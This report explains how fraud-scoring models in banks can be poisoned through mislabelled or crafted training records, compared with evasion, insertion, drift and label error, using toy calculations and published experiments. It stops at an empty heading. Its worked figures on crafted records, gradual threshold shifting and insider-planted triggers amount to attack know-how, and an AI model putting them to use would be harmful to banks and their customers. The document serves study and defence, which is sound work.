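# Explanations as a defence against poisoned training data and inserted transactions in fraud scoring

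## How a fraud model scores transactions and learns from its own decisions

Fraud scoring automatically rates how likely payments are to be fraudulent. Banks, card issuers and online merchants rely on it because they process far more payments than their staff could inspect, and because money is hard to recover once it has left an account. A statistical model takes what the institution knows about a payment and returns a fraud score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The institution trains the model on past transactions labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and retrains it as customers and fraudsters change their habits.

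Many of those labels come from the institution's own decisions, so a fraudster whose payments get through may leave records in the training data that teach the next version of the model something false. Researchers call this data poisoning. Many institutions also compute feature attributions, which divide a score among the model's inputs, so that staff can see why a payment raised an alert. If a poisoned model scores payments for odd reasons, the attributions might reveal the poisoning, depending on how the model works and where its training data come from.

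### How many banks use them

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and collects data from them every year on new technology. More than 85% of these banks use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board. In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for fraud detection. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) puts those ten at about 26% of the supervised banks with such a system in production. That implies some 38 banks, far fewer than use AI overall, and roughly a third of the 110 that reported for 2024 if both figures come from the same annual return.

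Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that this number rose between 2023 and 2024. The sampled banks mainly used models built from decision trees, and neural networks were the other common choice for fraud. They warn against generalising from such a small sample. The count is also uncertain because it is not settled whether logistic regression, an older statistical method that also produces a score, qualifies as AI under EU law. The count excludes merchants and card processors.

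### One transfer, from raw fields to a decision

When a customer sends €900 at 23:40, from her phone, to someone she has never paid before, the bank receives only a short list of raw fields. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) uses transfer records from an Italian bank, each with eight fields: the amount, the customer's identifier, the date and time, the IP address of the request, the payee's account number, the country of that account, the network and country of the connection, and the identifier of the online session. Other institutions also record details of the device.

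An amount of €900 means little by itself. The bank therefore computes aggregated features, which are model inputs that summarise the customer's past transactions. Examples are the sum she has sent to this payee in 30 days (here zero), the number of transfers since yesterday, and how far this amount is from her usual one. If her transfers average €120 with a standard deviation of €80, then €900 is (900 − 120) / 80 = 9.75 standard deviations above her mean. For a customer with an average of €850 and a standard deviation of €200, the same payment is 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early fraud models already profiled customers in this way, on the idea that the same payment can be routine for one person and suspicious for another.

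Aggregation limits what an outsider can do. Whoever controls an account can choose the amount and timing of a payment, but the bank's system computes the aggregated features from the account's history. However, every accepted payment becomes part of that history. Once the bank has accepted the €900 payment, the payee is no longer new, the 30-day sum is €900 and the customer's average has gone up. The next transfer to the same person may well score lower, even though the bank has not retrained the model.

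The bank compares the model's score with thresholds it chooses. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.9 (invented numbers, since banks do not publish theirs). The bank would accept any transfer scoring below 0.5, refuse any above 0.9 and hold the rest for an analyst. If our transfer scored 0.72, it would be held. The banks in the ECB's workshops described a similar arrangement, in which the model raises alerts in real time and fraud investigators follow them up. All of them kept people involved, though at some banks this meant reviewing cases afterwards, for instance when a client complained.

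### What the model computes

The ECB mentions gradient boosting as an example of the established techniques that banks use for this work. A gradient-boosted model is a sum of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features (does the amount lie more than three standard deviations above the mean? has the customer paid this payee before?), and each path through the questions ends in a leaf that holds a number. To score a transaction x, the model adds up the numbers from the leaves that x reaches and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

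F(x) = F₀ + η · [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)],  score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

Here F₀ is a starting value that reflects how common fraud is, f₁ to f_M are the trees, and η is a small factor that limits each tree's influence. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the current errors. The error for a training record is y − score(x), where the label y is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. A record labelled fraud with a score of 0.1 has an error of 0.9, so the new tree raises the scores of similar transactions. A record labelled legitimate with a score of 0.6 has an error of −0.6, which pushes the scores of similar transactions down. The algorithm can't check y against what really happened. If the second record is in fact a fraud that nobody caught, its error wrongly pushes down the score of every transaction that lands in the same leaf.

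### Where the labels come from, and when

Analysts supply some labels when they work through alerts, usually within hours or days. Customers supply others by reporting transfers they did not make or, for card payments, by asking for a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's side. These reports come late because the customer must first notice the loss and the bank must then investigate. The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives customers up to 13 months after the debit to notify their bank of a payment they did not authorise.

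Scams lengthen the delay further. A victim who sends money to a fake investment firm authorises the payment himself and may believe in the investment for months. Scams that target credit transfers drove a rise in payment-fraud losses to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to MLex's *EU banks should bolster customer protection as fraud shifts, report says* (2025), a summary of a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the ECB.

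The bank labels every other transaction legitimate by default if it accepted the payment and nobody has complained. Paladini and colleagues build this into their model of a bank, which assigns all labels itself. Staff review only the transactions that the fraud model flags, so a fraud that passes is stored as a legitimate example without the attacker having to change any label, and the next fraud model learns from it.

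Real banks are somewhat better off than this, since some victims do call. How much this helps probably depends on who controls the account. A customer who has lost money has good reason to complain, and her complaint corrects the record, though late. But a fraudster who moves money between accounts he controls will not complain, so the default label on those payments can remain permanently. Refusals also distort the record, because when the bank blocks a genuine payment and the customer pays another way, the bank may never learn that its model was wrong.

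### Why a few wrong labels can matter

Fraud is rare, making up about 1% of transactions or less. If 1,000 of a million transfers are fraudulent, a model that accepts every transfer is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a fraud model. A decent model might flag 80% of the frauds and only 1% of the genuine transfers. It would then raise 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of its alerts would be frauds. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more fraud through.

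In the same example, undetected fraud also puts wrong labels in the training data. The 200 frauds that the model missed are a fifth of all the fraud, but they equal only 0.02% of the 999,000 genuine transfers, and no overall statistic would reveal them. Until someone reports them, the next model learns from 800 frauds labelled as fraud and 200 that look like fraud but are labelled genuine.

The effect can be even larger within a single leaf. If a leaf contains four near-identical frauds, each with a current score of 0.2, correct labels give each an error of 0.8, for a total of 3.2. If one of the four is labelled legitimate, its error is −0.2, the total drops to 2.2, and the tree's upward correction shrinks by almost a third. If the leaf holds nothing else, further trees will move its score towards 0.75, rather than towards 1 as they would with correct labels. Developers often compensate for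 the rarity of fraud by giving frauds extra weight in training or discarding most of the legitimate records, but neither step corrects a fraud that is labelled legitimate.

### Retraining

A fraud model becomes outdated as customers move house, have children and change banks, and as fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. Lunghi and colleagues list this constant need to adapt as one of the features that distinguish fraud detection from tasks such as image recognition. Paladini and colleagues assume that models are retrained automatically at fixed intervals on newly arrived transactions, which they regard as expected in a modern system. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes pipelines that run continuously and keep reusing model outputs as later inputs.

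The newest transactions are the most useful for keeping a model up to date with new habits, but their labels have had the least time to be corrected. A bank can leave out the last few months and release a model that is already out of date, or include them and accept that some of the frauds are still labelled legitimate.

Banks described a more cautious practice to the ECB than the research literature assumes. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment, and Singh and colleagues give stability and auditability as the reason. This still allows supervised retraining. If people build, test and release each new version, the bank could compare it with the old one before it affects customers. It is less clear that anyone checks the data at that point. Few of the banks had automated validation tools, and only a few said that they effectively applied data management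 standards in practice and adapted them to AI. These are the banks' own accounts, which the ECB reported without a supervisory assessment.

### Which explanations exist already

Most of the banks in the workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Experts review the model's parameters before release. Afterwards, the banks regularly check its performance and whether its outcomes look plausible, using tools that quantify how much each input variable contributes. Some had hired outside firms to calculate how much each feature contributes to a model's output, a method known as feature attribution. However, the banks did not agree on what "explainability" means, and some could name the main risk drivers behind an output but not the detailed path to it.

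People want different things from these tools. An investigator with a queue of alerts wants to know what raised a score, such as an unfamiliar payee or a large amount, so that she knows what to check first. Machado is concerned with control, which requires that risk managers can challenge a model, internal auditors can review it independently, and senior managers can answer for its use. *Explainable AI in Big Data Fraud Detection* (Jain, Kulkarni and Lin, 2025) suggests counterfactual explanations for customers, who need something simpler. These state what would have changed the outcome, such as making the payment from the customer's registered phone. For analysts and auditors, the paper proposes two widely used tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a score among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. LIME fits a simple model around a single case.

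Jain and colleagues describe a design rather than a running system, but it addresses a real constraint, because payments must clear in moments and full attributions take computing time. They would compute full attributions only for cases under manual review and use stored or approximate explanations for the rest. A bank that does this knows most about the payments it already suspects, whereas a payment that misleads the next model is, almost by definition, one that raised no alert. Banks' existing tools could therefore help defend against poisoning, but the explanations they routinely produce may cover the wrong payments. A bank would also have to compute attributions for accepted transactions, or for a fixed set of transactions each time a new version of the model is ready.

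### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. For systems that continue to learn in use, it also requires precautions against feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Both duties would suit a fraud model, but they don't apply to most fraud models, because point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. The banks in the workshops also expected a low-risk classification in most cases, though many had not finished their assessment.

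The exception depends on purpose, so a bank that also used its fraud model to judge creditworthiness probably could not rely on it. The ECB's material from November 2025 gave August 2026 as the date for most of the Act's provisions. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 has since postponed the high-risk duties such a bank would face (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For the uses listed in Annex III, those duties now begin on 2 December 2027.

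## How poisoning differs from evasion, insertion, drift and label error

Data poisoning is one of several reasons a fraud model can begin to give fraudulent payments low scores. The remedy depends on the cause, so it matters which one a bank is facing. A toy model with two inputs can show how the causes differ.

### A model with four cells

Suppose a bank's fraud model considers only whether a transfer's payee is new to the customer and whether the amount is high, so every transfer falls into one of four cells. The bank has 10,000 past transactions, and the model's score for a cell is the share of past transactions in that cell that are labelled as fraud.

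| Cell | Records | Frauds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7,000 | 7 | 0.001 |
| High amount only | 2,000 | 20 | 0.01 |
| New payee only | 900 | 18 | 0.02 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

The bank reviews any transfer that scores 0.50 or more, and only high payments to new payees score that high. This catches 60 of the 105 frauds and produces 40 false alarms.

Now suppose that 100 crafted transactions labelled legitimate enter the "both" cell. After retraining, the cell's score is 60/200 = 0.30, so the bank stops reviewing these transfers and catches no fraud. Even 21 crafted records would have been enough, since 60/121 is just under 0.50. Yet the overall figures barely change. The share of fraud in the records goes from 1.05% to 1.04%, and the model's accuracy on the original 10,000 transactions drops from 99.15% to 98.95%.

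### What changes, and who intends it

| Term | What changes | Who intends it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training records, and through them the model | An attacker who wants the model to behave differently |
| Evasion | The payment that the model is scoring | An attacker who wants that payment accepted |
| Insertion | The account history from which the bank computes aggregated features | An attacker who wants a later payment accepted |
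| Drift | What genuine customers or fraudsters do | Nobody is aiming at the model |
| Label error | The recorded label of a transaction | Nobody |

In evasion, a fraudster keeps his payment just small enough to count as ordinary, so it lands in the "new payee only" cell and scores 0.02. In insertion, an earlier small payment has made the payee familiar, so a high payment lands in "high amount only" and scores 0.01. Both leave the model unchanged, and the next customer's transfer scores as it would have anyway. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, points out that poisoning lasts longer because it happens during training.

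Drift is a change in the world. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) formally defines it as a change, larger than a set tolerance, in the joint distribution of transactions' features and class (fraudulent or genuine) from one period to the next. Suppose the bank's customers start buying furniture from small online shops, which adds 100 genuine high payments to new payees. The cell's score falls to 60/200 = 0.30, as it did under attack, but here the score is correct because the extra payments reflect a real change in customers' behaviour.

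Label error can produce the same score. If 30 of the 60 frauds in the cell go unreported and the bank stores them as legitimate, the score is 30/100 = 0.30. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) observes that such errors are to be expected when some customers rarely read their card statements.

So a bank can't tell from the score alone which of the three has happened. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) distinguish poisoning from noise by intent, since noise comes from faulty measurement or human mistakes, whereas a malicious party designs poisoned records to do damage and escape notice. They argue that existing drift detectors cannot separate genuine drift from malicious drift, because they measure how far new data differ from old data and do not examine what the new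 records contain.

### What an outside fraudster controls

Someone who takes over a bank account can choose the number, amounts and times of transfers, but Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank sets the aggregated features and the labels. For stolen cards, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues sort the inputs in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) by what the thief can do with them. He controls some, such as the amount. He may know others but cannot change them, such as fixed details of the card. He neither sees nor sets the rest, chiefly the aggregated history of the card and of the payment terminal. In principle he could steer the aggregated features by choosing his payments, but he would need to know the formulas and the past transactions. Malware on the victim's device can reveal the card's history, though this takes far more work than stealing a card. Most card thieves do not seem to bother, since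 their first fraud on a new card shows little sign of adapting to the cardholder's habits.

An account that the fraudster opened himself is a different matter. He knows its whole history because he made it.

Security researchers also classify attackers by how much they know about the model, as white-box, grey-box or black-box. In the white-box case of Paladini and colleagues, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's parameters, which they consider hardly achievable against a real bank. Their grey-box attacker knows the features, the retraining schedule and some of the victims' past payments, while their black-box attacker has only some past payments. An outsider also learns slowly, because he can't test a payment without making it, and he may lose the card if an attempt is refused. But he rarely has to fool a person, so a crafted payment can look quite odd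 as long as its score is low.

Outsiders have some influence over labels, because although they cannot write a label, they can predict it from the bank's default. SAGE repeats the usual distinction between label-flipping attacks, which alter labels, and clean-label attacks, which alter features and leave labels alone. Fraud does not fit this distinction neatly. If the bank records a theft as legitimate, the label is false even though the thief did not alter it. But if a fraudster sends money between two of his own accounts purely to influence the model, nobody has lost anything, and "legitimate" is arguably the correct label.

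### Whether an outsider can supply enough records

Lunghi and three colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning is not a realistic worry in fraud scoring. They reasoned that production systems handle so many transactions a day that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to insert enough to affect training. One of the four works for Worldline, a payment processor, so their judgement deserves some weight.

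To push the toy model's "both" cell below 0.50, the crafted records must make up just over a fifth of the cell. At a bank with 10 million transactions in the same proportions, the cell would have 100,000 records, and the attacker would need more than 20,000 accepted payments. But a real model has dozens of features and divides transactions far more finely, so the number needed depends on the size of the group the attacker cares about. If that group has 100 records, 21 are again enough. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studied attacks on groups picked out by matching features and found that they succeeded on tabular data, text and images, without knowledge of the training data or the type of model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the number of records required grows with the size of the group.

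A small group is also less useful to the fraudster, whose later thefts must fall into it too, and developers often stop trees from forming very small leaves. A large volume of training data protects a bank well against a general decline of its model, but much less against a local one.

### Insiders and suppliers

These limits don't apply to someone with access to the training data. An employee who can edit the records could place 21 legitimate labels in the "both" cell in an afternoon, without making any payments. A firm that sells labelled fraud data to banks could do the same to all its clients.

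NIST distinguishes control over training data from control over labels, source code and the model itself. An attacker who controls the model can change its parameters directly, which is called model poisoning. This is a risk for a bank that buys a ready-made model or pays another company to train one. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that a dishonest trainer has every reason to keep the model accurate on ordinary data, since the customer will test it before accepting it. Some institutions train a shared fraud model through federated learning, in which they exchange parameter updates but keep their customers' data to themselves. Zeng and colleagues point out that the server that combines the updates is not allowed to inspect the data behind them, so it must rely on statistical checks to spot a malicious participant.

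### Why an outsider has to work gradually

The 100 crafted transactions in the example would not easily get into the records. Each is a high payment to a new payee, so it scores 0.60 and the bank holds it for review. It becomes a legitimate example only if an analyst clears it. An outsider can add records only where the current model already accepts them, and those records have little effect. If he makes 100 payments in the "new payee only" cell, that cell's score falls from 0.02 to 18/1,000 = 0.018, while the "both" cell stays at 0.60.

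In the four-cell model, then, he is stuck. He has more options against a real model because amounts vary continuously and the model learns its threshold for a suspicious amount from the data. If payments just below that threshold are accepted and stored as legitimate, they can raise it slightly at the next retraining. Somewhat larger payments then get through and influence the following retraining. The attack that Paladini and colleagues simulated on bank transfers works this way, with a pause for each retraining.

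Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast such an attack can go against a very simple detector. It takes the average of its n training points as the centre of normal behaviour and rejects anything further than a distance r from it. The attacker can add points but cannot change old ones. An accepted point lies within r of the centre, so it can move the centre by at most about r/n. What follows depends on how long the detector keeps its data. Let D be the total shift, measured in multiples of r, after i crafted points:

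- if the detector keeps every point, D ≤ ln(1 + i/n);
- if it keeps a fixed number n and discards old points as new ones arrive, D = i/n.

With n = 1,000, shifting the centre by three times r takes at least 19,086 points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Shifting it by five times r takes at least 147,413 and 5,000. A long memory makes each new point count for less, but it also makes the detector slow to follow genuine changes, which is why old data is discarded. Banks that retrain on recent months face the same trade-off.

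These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov show that the attacker's progress falls sharply if he controls only a limited share of it. Their detector also learns without labels, whereas a fraud model learns from confirmed frauds, which keep the score from falling. The figures therefore don't apply to fraud scoring, but there too the attacker must get past the current model.

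Zeng and colleagues report a simulation by Zhan and colleagues (2024) in which an attacker added a few malicious records in each round of retraining. The share of misclassified cases was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. Anyone watching the error rate would have had little cause for alarm for most of the attack. The data were synthetic and had only two dimensions, so the timing is a poor guide to how quickly an attack on a bank would take effect.

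### Planting a trigger

Gradual poisoning moves the boundary between accepted and suspicious payments. An attacker can instead train a backdoor into the model, a hidden exception that a trigger activates. In the best-known demonstration, which Cinà and colleagues recount, researchers trained a traffic-sign classifier on images with a small yellow sticker and false labels. The classifier then classified stop signs as speed limits when they had the sticker, but still classified signs without it correctly.

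Suppose the bank's model has a third yes/no feature, whether an optional field contains an unusual value, and none of the 100 genuine records in the "both" cell has that value. An insider adds 20 records that combine a new payee, a high amount and the unusual value, all labelled legitimate. If the model splits the cell on this feature, payments with the unusual value score 0/20 = 0, while payments without it still score 60/100 = 0.60. The bank still catches the same frauds, and no test on ordinary transactions would reveal the change. By contrast, gradual poisoning that lowers a cell's score benefits every fraudster who uses that kind of payment, so the bank will eventually see the losses.

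NIST notes that a backdoor attacker needs control during training, to plant the trigger, and during use, to present it. An outsider would find it hard to plant the trigger. He can attach an unusual value to small payments that the bank accepts, but those already score close to zero, so learning to link the value with a low score would barely reduce the model's training error. Some models might still learn the link and apply it to larger payments. Overall, triggers seem to be more of a threat from insiders and suppliers than from ordinary fraudsters.

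### Hiding fraud and causing false alarms

The attacks described so far aim to get fraud approved, which researchers call attacks on integrity. An attacker may also want genuine payments to fail, which is an attack on availability. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company that floods an email filter with spam mentioning a competitor's name, so that the filter learns to discard the competitor's real messages. In payments, a rival might want a shop's customers to have their cards refused, or a gang might want to overwhelm the bank's investigators with alerts while it moves money elsewhere.

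This is harder to do through the training data. Raising the "new payee only" cell from 0.02 to 0.50 takes 864 additional records with fraud labels ((18 + 864)/(900 + 864) = 0.50). Pulling the "both" cell under the threshold takes 21 legitimate labels. Most fraud labels also follow an investigation or a complaint, so the bank has had some reason to examine them. NIST says availability attacks usually show up in standard performance measures, but describes targeted poisoning as notoriously difficult to defend against.

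### Cases that fit more than one definition

If a thief pays with a stolen card and the bank accepts the payment, that is evasion. If the bank then retrains its model before anyone corrects the label, the model learns from the same payment that such payments are legitimate. Whether this happens depends largely on timing. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real system, where only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Waiting two weeks before training on card payments would avoid most of the wrong labels.

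When a fraudulent payment evades detection and enters the training data labelled as legitimate, it is poisoning if the thief planned for the retraining and a label error if he only wanted the money. The record and its effect on the model are the same in both cases, and so is the repair, which is to correct the label and retrain the model. Intent still matters because a poisoner will return with larger payments.

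The bank may not notice in either case. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), labels that are delayed at random only make the bank's performance figures out of date, but the figures become biased when the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive. For example, a fraud that the model accepted and nobody reported counts as a correct decision.

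The opposite problem arises when a customer makes a payment and then claims that a thief made it. If the bank believes her, it stores a genuine payment as fraud. She is lying to get a refund, not to influence the model, so for training purposes this is a label error. It would be poisoning if a group filed such claims to raise the scores of one shop's customers. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes models trained partly on labels from customers' complaints. Outsiders can influence labels there, contrary to what Paladini and colleagues assume for bank transfers, but mainly in ways that cause false alarms.

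The hardest case to classify is a new method of fraud that spreads. Someone finds that a certain kind of payment gets through and posts it in a chat group, and within weeks hundreds of people are copying it. This is drift, because fraud itself has changed. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) counts fraudsters' changing techniques as drift alongside customers' changing habits. Each copier is also evading the model, and the payments that nobody reports enter the training data labelled as legitimate. Although no one planned it, the combined effect can equal that of a planned attack.

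Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that the pattern over time could help distinguish drift from poisoning, since genuine drift should become increasingly common, while attacks tend to come in bursts and make up a small part of the data. This may not hold for fraud. A type of fraud can spread quickly and disappear once banks react, and a patient poisoner has good reason to increase his payments as steadily as a real trend would. The accounts behind the payments would give better evidence. Hundreds of unconnected victims point to a real fraud trend, while a few linked accounts that keep paying each other, with no victims, point to someone trying to poison the model.

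## What poisoned records did to fraud models in experiments

An outside fraudster cannot set the labels in the training data, and he must get every transaction he crafts past the current model before it can enter that data. Paladini and colleagues simulated how much he could steal under those limits, in what they believe is the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. Their simulated attacker targeted six fraud models for two months, using the accounts of real customers of an Italian bank.

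### A simulated bank and its attacker

The main dataset holds 475,767 transfers that 58,508 customers made between October 2014 and February 2015. About 4,800 are fraudulent, but only 627 of those are real. The researchers generated the rest with a procedure that banking experts had validated. It imitates two common schemes, in which a thief either uses stolen credentials or redirects a payment the customer is making.

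Three of the models were logistic regression, a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that best separates fraud from genuine payments. Two used decision trees: XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees. The sixth, which the paper calls active learning, combined the random forest with a neural network that detects unusual transactions. Each model had about 30 inputs, mostly aggregated features.

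All six models caught between 90% and 94% of the frauds in testing but also flagged between 4.4% and 9.4% of genuine transfers, so roughly four in five or more of their alerts were false. The simulated bank retrained them every week or every two weeks and gave recent transfers more weight. A transfer t hours old had a weight of e^(−t/4380), so one from four months ago counted about half as much as a new one.

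In each run the attacker had access to 30 customers' accounts and knew some or all of their past payments. He could test a payment on a stand-in for the bank's model before making it. When he had limited knowledge of the bank's system, he trained the stand-in on older transfers from the same bank, and it rejected about nine in ten of the payments he tested.

The attack then ran in rounds, one for each retraining. If the bank's model flagged a payment, the bank froze the account and the attacker lost that victim. If the model accepted it, the attacker waited for the bank to retrain and then tried to take more.

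### What the attacker stole

With limited knowledge, the attacker took between €41,995 and €388,342 (averaged over three runs), depending on the model and how fast he raised his demands. That is about €1,400 to €12,900 from each of the 30 victims. The bank eventually flagged a payment for 53% to 91% of the victims, but often after earlier payments had gone through.

An attacker with full knowledge of the bank's model could check every payment against an exact copy of it. The bank never flagged any of these payments, and the attacker stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231. An attacker with partial knowledge, who knew the model's features and retraining schedule, did not consistently steal more than one who knew neither.

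The random forest and the active-learning model lost the least to attackers with limited knowledge, never much more than €105,000. They also flagged the most genuine transfers, at 7.3% and 9.4%. Some of their resistance may therefore come from flagging more transfers overall, which a bank could also achieve with another model by lowering its alert threshold.

Crafted transactions made up only 0.011% to 0.043% of the data, or about 55 to 203 of 475,767 payments. Paladini and colleagues report these shares as values from 114.89 to 425.81, in units that seem to be ten-thousandths of a percent. The values move in steps of 0.70, which matches the effect of adding or removing one payment in one of three runs. With limited knowledge, the attacker never placed more than about 114 crafted transactions.

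The payments varied widely in size. The smallest total stolen, with the random forest, works out at about 88 payments of €480 each, and the largest, with the SVM, at about 167 payments of €6,200 each. The average transfer in the bank's data was about €1,800.

### How much of the loss was poisoning

Paladini and colleagues retrained the model in every run, so these results do not show how much of the loss was due to poisoning. An attacker would also have stolen money from a model that was never retrained, and no run measured how much. The results therefore seem to contradict the view that outsiders cannot supply enough records to poison a fraud model, but they do not disprove it.

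The attacker's payments could succeed in three ways. Some evaded the model as it stood. Others were helped by the earlier payments he had inserted into the account history. Only the remaining losses came from changes in the model after retraining. Two more experiments could separate these effects. In one, the bank would never retrain. In the other, it would retrain without the crafted transactions but leave them in the account histories.

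Poisoning may well have been the smallest of the three. The XGBoost model had 32 trees, each of which sorted several hundred thousand transactions into at most four leaves. A hundred wrong labels would hardly change the score of a large leaf. They could matter in a small one, as in the four-cell example, but the paper does not report how many transactions each leaf held.

The neural network provides the best evidence that retraining had a real effect. Against this model, an attacker with full knowledge took between €461,355 and €555,422 when the bank retrained every two weeks, and between €728,843 and €913,697 when it retrained weekly. The other models showed no such difference. Weekly retraining also gave the attacker about twice as many rounds, so the difference may not be due to retraining alone.

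*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a master's thesis by Ventura from the same university, has the same problem. Ventura attacked eight models and let the attacker control more details of each payment, including the payee's account and the internet connection. When the models were retrained weekly, an attacker with full knowledge took up to €11.3 million from no more than 15 victims, an average of at least €750,000 each. Few customers have that much in their account, and even fewer would not notice losing it over eight weeks.

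Against Ventura's random forest, the attacker stole €8.7 million when the model was retrained weekly and €2.1 million when it was retrained every two weeks. Weekly retraining gave the attacker more rounds, which would produce a gap like this even if the model never changed. For example, an attacker who doubles the amount stolen each round collects 15 times the first theft after four rounds and 255 times after eight.

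### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence. It assumes that the bank starts with trusted training data that staff have checked. The bank takes genuine transfers and changes the payee and details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the connection. It leaves the amount and time alone because a careful thief would imitate those. It then runs the altered transfers through its model, keeps those the model accepts, labels them as fraud and trains again. The bank repeats this at every retraining, so the training data always includes examples of the kind of fraud the model currently misses.

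The table gives the money stolen per run, averaged over the attacker's three strategies, with retraining every two weeks.

| Model | No knowledge of the model | Same, with defence | Full knowledge | Same, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
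| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| SVM | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |

XGBoost improved the most and stopped nearly every attack by someone with limited knowledge. The active-learning model barely improved, and in one setting its losses rose from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this 31.89% increase in losses as the low end of the savings.

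The defence is primarily against evasion, and it works mainly by catching the attacker's first payments. Against an attacker with no knowledge of the model, XGBoost took about 11 days to detect a crafted transaction without the defence and less than three days with it. This also keeps poisoned records out of later training data, because a victim supplies none if the bank protects them at the first attempt. Once a first payment got through, the defence was much less useful. In one setting the SVM's weekly losses grew faster with the defence than without it, though they started far lower.

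The defence increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. If a model wrongly flags 5% of genuine transfers, the defence would raise that to between 5.7% and 9.1%. For a bank with a million transfers a month, the upper figure means about 41,000 extra alerts a month. Staff would have to review them, or some customers would have to wait.

The artificial frauds also depend on a guess about what the thief cannot imitate. Ventura's attacker could choose several of the details that the defence changes. A bank that trained against one kind of thief might therefore do worse against a better equipped one. Paladini and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

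### Wrong labels and triggers in insurance data

An insider can change the records directly, without making any payments. Zeng and colleagues list random corruption of labels among the attacks that make a fraud model's mistakes more costly. The harm depends on which labels change, as illustrated by a public dataset of car-insurance claims with 923 fraudulent claims and 14,497 genuine ones.

If someone flips 5% of these labels at random, about 46 frauds become "genuine" and about 725 genuine claims become "fraud", so 45% of the records labelled as fraud are now wrong. This would mostly teach the model to suspect honest customers. If the same person flips the same number of labels but picks only frauds, 771 of the 923 frauds become "genuine", and the model has only 152 labelled frauds left to learn from. The percentage of flipped labels is therefore of little use in judging an attack on fraud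 detection without the direction of the flips.

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, used this dataset to test triggers, which are combinations of feature values chosen by an attacker. They added records with a trigger and a false outcome, retrained the model, and checked whether other records with the same trigger also received the outcome the attacker wanted. They tested a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, and repeated the experiment on health-insurance data, where the models predict how much a customer will claim. Four of the six researchers work for Debeka, a German insurer.

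Adding a single record to a health model's training set of 11,123 halved the predicted claim for that record. Adding a few more also sharply lowered the predictions for similar customers, while the model's overall error stayed the same. A dishonest broker could exploit this to get clients lower premiums.

The fraud models were far harder to poison. In most cases the attacker needed at least 200 identical records in a training set of 12,335 before the model accepted even an exact copy of the crafted claim. When the researchers varied the added records to make them less conspicuous, the attack failed completely against the gradient-boosted model, even with 1,000 added records. One attack on the neural network needed only 40 identical records to get the exact copy accepted. It used a car make that appeared three times in the training data, so the model had almost no other examples of that make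 to learn from. Making the trigger work reliably for other claims still took more than 200 records.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the fraud models resisted because the data had more features and because the models were built to catch as much fraud as possible. Two training settings for the gradient-boosted model are consistent with this explanation. Each leaf in its trees had to contain at least 170 records, compared with 27 in the health model, so fewer than 170 crafted records could never form a leaf on their own. The model also gave each fraud about 60 times the weight of a genuine claim, so 200 records labelled genuine counted for about as much as three frauds.

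A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers allowed leaves as small as 20 records and made the model more complex in other ways, it became much easier to attack, though it still performed well on ordinary claims. They changed several settings at once, so leaf size may not be the only cause, but a bank could easily test a minimum leaf size.

These models would be a poor fit for payments. They caught 88 of the 92 frauds in the test set but flagged 639 of 1,450 genuine claims. An insurer may be able to accept that if staff check the flagged claims, but a bank could not hold 44% of its customers' transfers. A model that flags fewer cases might also be easier to poison.

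### CatBack and card payments

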